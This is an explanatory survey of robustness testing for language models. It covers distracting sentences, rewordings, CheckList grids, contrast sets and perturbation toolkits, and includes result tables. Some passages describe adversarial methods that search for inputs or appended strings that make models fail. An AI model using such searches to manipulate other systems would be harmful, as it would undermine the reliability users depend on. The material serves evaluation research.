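# Measuring separate aspects of robustness in language models alongside accuracy

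## What an accuracy score measures and what it averages away

In language model testing, robustness is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its inputs or working conditions differ from those of the standard test. A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write, classify or answer questions. Developers mostly judge these programs by accuracy, the share of test items they get right. An accurate model may not be robust. It may answer 90% of a test set correctly and still fail when someone rewords the questions, changes one important word, or runs the same task again. Researchers have built separate tests for these failures but disagree about whether the tests measure different things and whether the results add much to the accuracy figure.

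### From a test set to a score

In the classic set-up, a developer collects labelled examples, such as film reviews that readers have marked as positive or negative, and shuffles them. The developer trains the model on most of them and scores it on the rest, which exposes a model that has only memorised its training reviews. But both sets come from the same source, with the same writers and the same habits of phrase, so a shortcut that works on the first will usually work on the second. Today's general-purpose models learn from a large part of the public web, and their developers score them on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions, rather than on a random sample held back from the training data. However, each benchmark question still has one fixed wording, and some of the questions may have ended up in the training text.

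For *N* test items with inputs \(x_i\) and correct answers \(y_i\), the accuracy of a model \(f\) is

\[
\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],
\]

where the bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every error therefore costs the same 1/*N*, whether the model misjudged a lukewarm review or misread a drug dose. Sorting the items into groups makes the fate of uncommon inputs visible. If group \(s\) makes up a share \(w_s\) of the test set, then

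\[
\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{Acc}_s(f),
\]

and a kind of input with a 1% share can move the score by one point at most, even if the model gets every case wrong. *Domino* (2022), a study of how to find systematic errors, lists subclasses that occur rarely in the training data among the common places where models do badly. Since the test set comes from the same source, the rarity that deprives the model of practice also keeps the failure out of the score. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example, in which high overall accuracy on scans masks a consistent inability to detect a rare but aggressive cancer subtype.

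The formula also uses only one output per item, so a single run with a single wording represents all the others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, use a statistical model to break the variation in test results into components. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, a difference the average doesn't show.

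NIST also separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions of the same kind, so a developer can learn little from it about how a model will perform on other kinds.

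### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, sort film reviews into positive and negative, and each gets 900 of 1,000 test reviews right. A's errors are spread evenly over all kinds of review. B misclassifies 80 of the 100 reviews that contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and 20 of the other 900. Suppose also that when someone adds typing errors to all 1,000 reviews and runs both classifiers again, A drops to 720 right answers and B only to 870.

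| | All reviews | With a negation (100) | Without one (900) | All reviews, typing errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 20% | 97.8% | 87% |

Programs A and B are both 90% accurate, but A leads by 70 points on reviews with a negation, and B leads by 15 on misspelt reviews. Which one is more robust therefore depends on whether we mean robustness to negation or to misspelling. The tie also depends on the mix of reviews in the test. If negations appeared in 30% of reviews instead of 10%, A would still score 90%, while B would fall to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 97.8%, or about 74%.

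### Words for the changes

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test input or to the conditions of the test. For example, the review "The film was not good" is negative. Misspelling "film" as "flim", or writing "The film was no good", is a meaning-preserving change, because the correct answer stays the same. Deleting "not" is an equally small edit, but it is meaning-changing, because the correct answer becomes positive. A sound classifier gives the same answer after the first kind of change and a different answer after the second. Both tests are needed, because a program that answered "negative" to everything would pass the first. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, calls the two lines of work complementary.

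"Meaning-preserving" is a loose term here, because it requires only that the correct answer stay the same. Adding "My sister liked the popcorn" to the review therefore counts, even though it adds information. Wang and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the label from changes that preserve the meaning. They also warn that many supposedly harmless perturbations are not harmless, citing a check of existing techniques in which a significant portion of the altered texts no longer had the original label or left human raters in disagreement about it. For instance, if "good" is replaced with "great" in the example, "The film was not great" might express either mild dislike or indifference.

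The data a model is used on can differ from the data it was trained or tested on, even when nobody has edited the inputs. This difference is called a distribution shift. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may be used on reviews of vacuum cleaners, or on film reviews that use slang such as "this was not it". It is unclear how well robustness to deliberate perturbations predicts behaviour under natural shifts. Wang and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no gain under natural ones.

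A slice is a subset of test items that share a property, such as the 100 reviews that contain a negation. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) note in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that weak slices are hard to find when nobody has annotated the groups. The table shows Classifier B's weakness only because somebody thought to count the reviews with a negation separately.

Measured robustness also depends on how the perturbation is chosen. A tester can draw misspellings at random and report the average result, while an adversary tries misspellings until one makes the model fail. Suppose each possible misspelling of a review has a 2% chance of flipping the answer, independently of the others. A random misspelling then flips the answer 2% of the time, while an adversary with 50 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% figure is closer to what ordinary users will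 encounter, and the 64% figure matters if someone gains by making the model fail. Toolkits now automate both kinds of perturbation.

### Distracting sentences, 2017

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gave an early demonstration using SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a passage from the paragraph. SQuAD is usually scored by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer, so the accuracy formula sums fractions instead of ones and zeros. The best system had reached 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people.

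Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged. To write the sentence, a program first made an altered copy of the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park", and combined the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. In the main version of the test, called AddSent, the program tried every approved sentence on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

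Under AddSent, the average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In a milder version, which added one approved sentence at random without consulting the model, their average works out at 46.6%. Nearly three quarters of the drop therefore required no search, although even the random sentence came from a stock that Jia and Liang had designed to mislead. A harsher version searched for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would confuse a given model, and lowered four models' scores from about 76% to under 7%. People's scores fell much less, from 92.6% to 89.2% with a random approved sentence and to 79.5% under AddSent. Much of the larger fall came from ordinary slips, because AddSent keeps the worst of several attempts.

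The original scores were a poor predictor of which systems would lose the most accuracy under AddSent. An ensemble version of BiDAF originally scored 80.0% and an ensemble version of Mnemonic Reader 79.1%, but under AddSent they scored 34.2% and 46.2%, so BiDAF went from leading by about one point to trailing by twelve. Jia and Liang also retrained a single BiDAF model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, which raised its AddSent score from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock of fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. A high score on a robustness test, like a high accuracy score, can therefore fail to hold when the test changes.

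Those models are long obsolete, but distraction still costs newer ones something. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, a single-author working paper, added an irrelevant passage to 60 graduate economics problems and found that accuracy over 38 models fell by 12.3 percentage points, with 37 of the 38 doing worse. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran reasoning models on eleven datasets. The plain average of the scores they give for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, is 80 on clean inputs, 74 with a random document added and 57 with a distractor written to fit the question. (Their own average is a harmonic mean, which weighs the worst scores more heavily and makes the last fall look larger.)

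### Rewording the benchmarks

Rewording a question is harder to dismiss as an unfair test than adding a sentence to it, because users reword questions all the time. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took about 53,000 questions from six widely used multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reword each one five times. They kept the four answer options in their original order and gave the questions to 34 models. They always took the option to which each model gave the highest probability, so random sampling could not account for any difference.

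Depending on the benchmark, models on average chose the same answer across all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, and chose two or more different answers for the rest. To see how this affected scores, Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 versions of each test, with a randomly chosen wording for every question, and compared the original score with the middle half of the results. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, the original score was above that range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. If the published wording were like any other, the original score should fall below the range for about as many models as above it.

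The drop in accuracy looks moderate. Scores across the six benchmarks averaged about 59% with the original wording and 54% with both the first and the last rewording, though the two figures may not be based on exactly the same questions. The drop may have occurred because models had seen the published wording during training, or because some of the machine-made rewordings were worse questions. Lunardi and colleagues say the rewordings need further checking by hand.

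The models' rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings that is 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark, so roughly 19 pairs of models in 20 kept their order. This supports using accuracy to compare models, but it was an easy test because average scores ranged from 24% to 87% and most pairs weren't close.

Consistent answers also don't always indicate an accurate model. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), more consistent models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the correlation was +0.79. Four of the weakest models have the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as expected if each chose the same option number every time.

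A small change in average accuracy can also hide larger changes in the results on individual questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded open-ended questions for 13 models and had people check about 1,250 of the pairs. In 92% to 98% of cases, the checkers agreed that both versions meant the same thing. Accuracy typically changed by less than five points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when graded by its majority result across all wordings, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. Some of those differences may be changes from a wrong answer to no answer, which the grading recorded separately and which should not affect accuracy. But the pattern also appears in stronger models. On a set of competition mathematics problems,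 GPT-4o scored 79.2% both ways, with different results on 9.7% of the problems.

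## Dividing robustness by ability and expected behaviour

One way of dividing robustness is to treat each aspect as something a model should be able to do, such as handling negation or ignoring a typing error. For each change to an input, the tester decides the expected behaviour in advance, then checks that the model's answers change when they should and only then. Researchers worked out most of this method between 2018 and 2020, on models that are now obsolete.

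### Swapping words between two sentences

Early work on natural language inference separated several causes of failure. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) examined three models trained on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. The models' ordinary accuracies were 88.2% for ESIM, 85.4% for DAM and 78.2% for a simpler conditional encoder.

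The test swapped two related words between the sentences of a pair. One training pair has a soccer game at sunset as its premise and a basketball game at sunrise as its hypothesis. After the swap, the soccer game is at sunrise and the basketball game is at sunset, which is still a contradiction. In another pair, the premise is that a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, and the hypothesis, which must then be true, is that two siblings are on a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" puts the girl on a bridge and the siblings on a footbridge. The hypothesis then may or may not be true, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. All the original sentences came from the training data, so unfamiliar words or sentence structures could not explain a failure.

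Sanchez Carmona and colleagues then looked at three factors, each on the subset of pairs where it would do the most damage:

- Insensitivity is the tendency to keep the old answer after an edit that changes the correct one. It should show up in the pairs whose correct label changed.
- An unseen word pair is one that never occurred in that order in training. For instance, no training example had "sunrise" in the premise and "sunset" in the hypothesis.
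- Polarity is the link between a word pair and the label it most often had in training. It does harm where the usual label is wrong.

| Accuracy (%) | ESIM | DAM | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, original order | 97.0 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Opposites, swapped | 93.3 | 94.6 | 73.2 |
| Opposites, swapped into an unseen order | 60.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| General and specific words, original order | 89.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
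| General and specific words, swapped | 64.8 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| General and specific words, swapped, correct label changed | 31.5 | 50.9 | 27.1 |
| General and specific words, swapped into an unseen order | 69.4 | 77.7 | 55.5 |

Swapping opposites barely affected ESIM and DAM. This apparent robustness could come from not noticing the swap, because the correct label is "contradiction" both before and after. To check this, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues replaced one of the opposites with a word close in meaning to the other. For example, where the premise mentioned an elderly woman, "a young mother" in the hypothesis became "an aged mother", and the correct label changed to neutral. ESIM was right on about 55% of the pairs whose label changed, and in 100 of its 131 errors it repeated its earlier answer. When swapping general and specific words changed the label, ESIM and the conditional encoder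 did slightly worse than random guessing among three labels.

All three models did worse on opposites when the two words appeared in an unseen order, though this result comes from only 40 pairs. For pairs of a general and a specific word, unseen order made no clear difference. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that the models' numerical representations of words already captured which word in these pairs was a kind of the other. This explanation fits the conditional encoder less well, because that model did not start from ready-made representations.

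The evidence on polarity is mixed. DAM was right on 98.5% of the swapped opposites whose usual label was "contradiction" but on only 44 of the other 69 (64%). However, 40 of those 69 were the unseen pairs, which had no usual label, and DAM got 24 of the remaining 29 (83%) right. The unswapped pairs of general and specific words are better evidence, since the models had seen all of them. Where the usual label was wrong, accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than on the whole sample.

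### The CheckList grid

These three factors help to explain failures on one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a scheme for finding failures on any language task. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers often test a program by checking its outputs for chosen inputs without looking at the code. The method therefore also works on commercial systems whose inner workings are secret.

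The tester fills in a grid whose rows are language abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and opposites, robustness, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronoun reference, who did what to whom, and logic. The "robustness" row covers typing errors and irrelevant additions, but tests in the other rows also check how behaviour holds up when the input changes.

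The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple inputs with known correct answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If \(f(x)\) is the label a model gives to input \(x\), \(s(x)\) is its sentiment score and \(x'\) is the altered input, the three conditions for a sentiment classifier are

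\[
f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') = f(x), \qquad s(x') \le s(x) + 0.1,
\]

where the last one applies when the tester has added a negative phrase. The failure rate is the share of cases that break the condition. (In the invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues also ignored any change of label that moved the model's probability by 0.1 or less.) Only the first condition contains a correct answer \(y\), so a tester can run the other two types on text that nobody has labelled. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets to airlines.

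The vocabulary row for Google's commercial sentiment system looks like this:

| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Expected output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes short sentences with clearly emotional words | "I despised that aircraft." | Negative | 15.0% |
| Invariance | Replaces one neutral word with another | "concerned that I'm about to fly" becomes "concerned when I'm about to fly" | Same label | 16.2% |
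| Directional expectation | Adds a negative phrase | "your service sucks" is followed by "You are lame." | Score rises by no more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

So for about a third of the tweets, adding an insult made Google's system rate the message as noticeably more positive.

Templates let a tester produce many cases quickly. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" has three gaps. With two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), a program can write 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of them negative. To make the lists longer, the tester can use a language model to suggest words that fit a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative. Google's system failed 76.4% of the cases from the negation template.

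In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling, along with versions of two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. Some of the failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place name replaced | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
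| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

These figures don't show how often the systems failed in everyday use. Ribeiro and colleagues picked tests with high failure rates for publication, and all the sentences from a template share one pattern, so a model that misreads the pattern can fail the whole test. But the tests found weaknesses that accuracy on a slice would have missed. On real film reviews containing a negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%, presumably because other words in most of those reviews also showed the writer's opinion.

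The grid also showed differences between models with nearly equal accuracy. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa that judged whether two questions were duplicates scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the standard test. When the questions differed only in whether they asked about someone's life before or after becoming an agent, BERT failed every case and RoBERTa failed none. RoBERTa failed every case in which "more optimistic" had to match "less pessimistic", while BERT failed 69.4%.

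### Does the grid help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment system, who already had their own tests for negation, among other things. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them, uncovering many bugs they hadn't known about.

In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template tools.

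| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list alone, although templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about forty. The groups were small, and participants rated the seriousness of the bugs they found, but another person who rated the same bugs reached almost the same totals.

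### Changing too much and changing too little

The invariance and directional tests catch opposite errors. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset with a separate set of questions for each error, built from questions that people had typed into the search engine Baidu. One of the errors is over-sensitivity, in which a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question. For example, one passage in the dataset states that opaque amber costs more than clear amber. BERT correctly chose the opaque kind when asked which is more expensive, but chose the clear kind when asked which has the higher price, with the two kinds named in the opposite order.

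An over-stable model relies on matching words and misses the difference that matters. For example, according to one passage, walking three kilometres takes 30–40 minutes and driving takes 5–10 minutes. An annotator changed the question from walking to driving. The sentence about walking still shares many words with the new question, so an over-stable model answers "30–40 minutes". Tang and colleagues also count Jia and Liang's distracting sentences as a test of over-stability, even though those sentences leave the correct answer unchanged. Over-stability is therefore somewhat broader than failing a sensitivity test.

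To measure over-sensitivity, Tang and colleagues use the different prediction rate. For a set \(Q\) of original questions \(q\) paired with rewordings \(q'\),

\[
\mathrm{DPR}(f) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,q') \in Q} \mathbb{1}[f(q) \neq f(q')].
\]

BERT gave two different answers on 22.7% of pairs, Baidu's model ERNIE on 19.9% and RoBERTa on 16.4%, counting pairs whether or not either answer was right. Answers changed more often when the rewording changed more of the words.

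The third aspect is generalisation, which here means answering questions from fields that were rare in training. Tang and colleagues took these from school subjects and financial reports. The F1 scores on each set were:

| | Ordinary test | Over-sensitivity set | Over-stability set | Generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.9 | 69.3 | 38.4 | 50.2 |
| ERNIE | 80.5 | 73.9 | 38.3 | 52.8 |
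| RoBERTa | 84.2 | 75.2 | 47.0 | 61.7 |

People scored 89.8 on a sample of the ordinary test and 86.4 on a sample of the three harder sets combined, so the harder questions were still answerable. But the table overstates how much worse models do on over-stability questions than on over-sensitivity questions. Tang and colleagues kept an over-stability question only if a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong, and they applied a similar filter to only half of the over-sensitivity questions. BERT wasn't used to select questions, but it probably makes many of the same mistakes as the other models.

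Generalisation also differs from the other two aspects because it doesn't compare a model's answers before and after a change. A low score may simply mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Among the school subjects, RoBERTa scored 34.6 on mathematics, 53.9 on chemistry and 79.3 on the topics outside mathematics, chemistry and language.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to a dataset's test items that usually changed the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In most cases, the experts had built the dataset themselves. They didn't look at any model's output while editing, so the edits did not favour or disadvantage a particular model.

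Under their measure, contrast consistency, a set counts only if the model gets every member right. For \(K\) sets \(C_1, \dots, C_K\), with the original included in each, it is

\[
\mathrm{CC}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \prod_{(x,y) \in C_k} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y].
\]

The product is 1 if all the answers in a set are right and 0 if any is wrong. Suppose a set contains "The film was good", "The film was not good" and "The film was not just good but superb". A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of a bad review gets two of the three right and scores 0 for the set. If a classifier gets 9 of the 12 sentences in four such sets right, its accuracy is 75%. Its consistency is also 75% if all three errors are in one set, but 25% if they are in three different sets.

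The measure also becomes stricter as sets grow. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 81% on sets of two and 59% on sets of five. This makes consistency scores hard to compare across datasets with different set sizes.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong model on each. The models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. Its consistency was 77.8%, so it failed 22.2% of the sets, which is close to the 22.0% sum of its error rates on the original and edited reviews. If its original accuracy also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong. It must then have given both versions the same label in nearly every failed set, which is the insensitivity that Sanchez Carmona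 and colleagues found in inference models.

The edits also exposed a weakness in a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. The parser handled both versions correctly in only 17.3% of sets, although it had two reasonable choices each time. It mostly attached the phrase to whichever word, the verb or the noun, it generally associated with "with".

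The models may have scored lower on the edited items because those items were harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues had team members who hadn't written the edits answer at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models on the same datasets. The 6.8-point drop was on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset where the model lost 15.1 points, so difficulty may account for a good part of the model's drop there.

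### The two-sided test in 2026

Testers still combine an invariance test with a sensitivity test, now on models that write whole paragraphs. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) evaluates systems that advise engineers and planners on natural hazards. For each of 1,412 questions, the system retrieves five research abstracts and a language model writes an answer based on them. Such questions seldom have an agreed correct answer, so *SCORE* compares the system's answers with one another.

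Each question is changed in two ways. Rewording it should leave the meaning of the answer the same, while changing the hazard, the place or both should produce a different answer. For example, a reworded question about how a hurricane would affect Miami's electrical grid should get much the same advice as the original, but a question about a heat wave there should get different advice. A system that always gives the same general advice would pass the first test and fail the second.

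Shomee and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both since superseded, to write the answers. On a scale where higher values mean more similar answers, similarity after rewording averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on which model wrote the answers and which other model judged them. GPT-4o's answers changed more than Gemini's when the hazard or place changed. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote more general answers, which is plausible because GPT-4o's answers scored higher on specific detail.

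The second test is weaker than a contrast set, which has a correct answer for each edited item. SCORE only checks whether the answer changed, so a system could pass by giving new advice that is wrong. It is also unclear how different the answers should be, since backup power is sensible advice for both hurricanes and heat waves. Each new question also goes through retrieval again, so a failure may come from the search rather than the language model. Ten human raters checked other parts of the framework on 50 answers, but they did not check the robustness scores.

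### Who chooses the abilities?

The main objection to this way of dividing robustness is that people choose the abilities and the list has no natural end. Ribeiro and colleagues call their ten abilities a starting point, and the Microsoft team added new ones in a single afternoon, including how a system handles texts of different lengths. Gardner and colleagues also leave the choice to experts and acknowledge that no set of edits can cover every input near the original. A model that passes may still fail on an ability that nobody thought to test. The choice of tests also affects any average, because if a tester writes ten tests of negation and one of typing errors, negation counts ten times as much.

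Gardner and colleagues reply that ordinary test sets are incomplete too. Failing a contrast set shows that a model lacks something the task requires, but passing can't show that the model has it. They argue that the same is true of the original test and every other kind of challenge test. As for the choice of abilities, people who build a dataset should already have thought about what it is meant to measure. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise offer CheckList as an addition to benchmarks. When the commercial systems passed some fairness tests, they concluded only that the systems were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

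The user study also suggests that the tests don't depend heavily on who writes them, because the two groups with the list of abilities came up with equivalents of almost all the published minimum functionality tests for duplicate questions. But both groups had the same list, so the study can't show that different people would choose the same abilities. Toolkits such as Robustness Gym and TextFlint focus more on changes that a program can make to a text, though somebody still has to choose those changes.

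The reply works well for individual failures. A system that rates "The food is not poor" as negative has made a mistake, no matter who wrote the sentence. The reply works less well for overall pass rates, since a model that passes 80% of one team's tests may pass 60% of another's.

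## Dividing robustness by the kind of change made to the input

A tester can also divide robustness by the kind of change made to the input, regardless of which ability the change tests. Misspelling a word, rewording a sentence and adding an irrelevant remark are then separate aspects. A program can make such changes to almost any text, so two teams that use the same program with the same settings give their models the same test. However, a low score shows which change lowered the model's performance but not which ability the model lacks. The tester also has to rely on the program to supply the correct answer for the changed input.

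### Robustness Gym's four kinds of test

By 2020 researchers had written many programs of this sort, but most of them could run only one kind of test. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, built a toolkit that handles four:

- A subpopulation is a slice of the existing test set, such as film reviews of under 50 words.
- A transformation changes the items by a rule, for instance by replacing words with synonyms.
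- An adversarial attack looks for a change that makes a particular model fail. Goel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that goes wrong when someone adds "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review.
- An evaluation set is a separate collection of items, which the tester either finds or writes. New film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist would count.

Slicing takes almost no extra computing or labor, because it reuses answers the model has already given. An attack can take a lot of computing, and building a new evaluation set takes people's time.

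The toolkit puts the results in a robustness report, a table in which each row gives the model's score on one test set and the mix of labels it predicted. The labels can help explain a low score. For example, typing errors lowered the accuracy of a BERT model on natural language inference, and the report showed that the model predicted "contradiction" much more often. Developers seldom published anything so detailed. In September 2020, Goel and colleagues checked the 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found evaluation results in the descriptions of only 6%.

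They tried the toolkit on one commercial system, Salesforce's Einstein sentiment classifier. In a three-hour session with a member of its team, they tested 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one public dataset. The team was mainly interested in bias, but the classifier did no worse than usual on texts containing any of nine identity-related words. On some topics its performance fell by up to 18% (the paper's abstract has "18%+"). It fell by 6% with typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on the public dataset.

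The 18% is the worst result of a long search and the other figures are not, so these figures together don't show that unfamiliar topics are the classifier's weakest point. If each of 172 groups had a 5% chance of scoring badly by luck, about nine would do so, compared with the 12 that Goel and colleagues found.

Goel and colleagues ran a larger study of entity linking, in which a program finds the names in a text and matches each one to a Wikipedia article. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first name is a car maker and the second a city in Nebraska. They compared three commercial systems with three academic ones on 100,000 names from Wikipedia. Bootleg, an academic system, scored 12 points higher than Microsoft's system, which came second. Microsoft's system beat the other two academic ones, so the abstract's statement that commercial systems trail their academic counterparts by 10%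 or more holds here only for Bootleg. All the systems did worse on rarely mentioned people and places. On AIDA, a set of news articles, a rule that always picks the most popular candidate beat the best commercial system by 1.7 points.

Scores also differed with capitalization. Google's system scored 54.1% on AIDA sentences in which every name was capitalized and 38.2% on those in which none was, while Microsoft's scored 66.0% and 35.7%. But the two slices contain different sentences, which may also differ in other ways. A transformation that removed the capitals from the same sentences would isolate their effect.

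### TextFlint's general and task-specific changes

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones, for English and Chinese. The general ones include typing errors, scanning errors ("l1ke" for "like"), contractions, and added user names and links like those in Twitter posts.

The task-specific changes often depend on the question the model is asked. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model judges the writer's opinion of one named thing, such as the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". TextFlint can reverse the opinion of the burgers, reverse the opinion of the fries, or add opinions about other things. Only the first alters the correct answer. Gui and colleagues tested ten models on restaurant reviews, including BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

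| Accuracy before → after (%) | Correct answer | Average of ten models | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" | Changes | 86.8 → 31.2 | 84.4 → 19.3 | 90.4 → 37.2 |
| "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" | Stays the same | 87.8 → 67.7 | 85.9 → 73.4 | 90.6 → 52.5 |
| Opinions about other things added | Stays the same | 86.8 → 66.6 | 84.4 → 44.6 | 90.4 → 56.0 |

The LSTM did better than BERT on the soggy fries change and worse on the other two. Its 19.3% accuracy is well below the 33% from guessing randomly among three labels, as we would expect if it mostly repeated its earlier answer.

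The kind of change mattered even more in named entity recognition, where a model marks the names in a text and sorts them into categories such as people and places. Across ten models, joining several sentences together lowered the average F1 score by 1.6 points, and misspelling the names lowered it by 9. Replacing each name with one from another category lowered it by 47, from 91 to 44. Although the models had rather different designs, they all scored between 41 and 47 on this last test, which may mean that many of the new names were ambiguous.

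Gui and colleagues ran more than 67,000 evaluations, using 95 models and systems and 6,903 altered datasets, and almost every model did much worse on the altered data. They conclude that most experimental models are "almost unusable" in real conditions. That conclusion is too strong, because the evaluations don't show how often users would produce such inputs, and a model that loses 47 points to one change may lose fewer than two to another.

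To check whether the altered texts still read like normal language, three native speakers rated 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation and task, scoring plausibility and grammar from 1 to 5. Most scores changed little. Using a double negative in sentiment texts ("I don't hate" for "I love") raised plausibility from 3.26 to 3.37, while joining unrelated sentences lowered it from 4.14 to 3.54. Deliberate misspellings lowered the grammar scores, as expected.

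However, the raters judged whether a text was natural, not whether its label was still correct, so some of the models' "errors" may have been correct answers.

### One sentence, eight changes

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, reduced the long list of possible changes to eight dimensions that apply to any task. They chose changes that real users or attackers might make and that researchers had already studied at length. Three of the dimensions alter characters, three alter words and two alter the whole sentence.

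The table shows the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." after each of the eight kinds of change. The last two columns show how often human raters judged an altered text valid after a light change (degree 0.1) and a heavy one (degree 0.5). A valid text had to keep both the correct label and the meaning that the label depends on.

| Level | Dimension | Altered sentence | Valid, light change | Valid, heavy change |
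|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing errors | I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy. | 94% | 6% |
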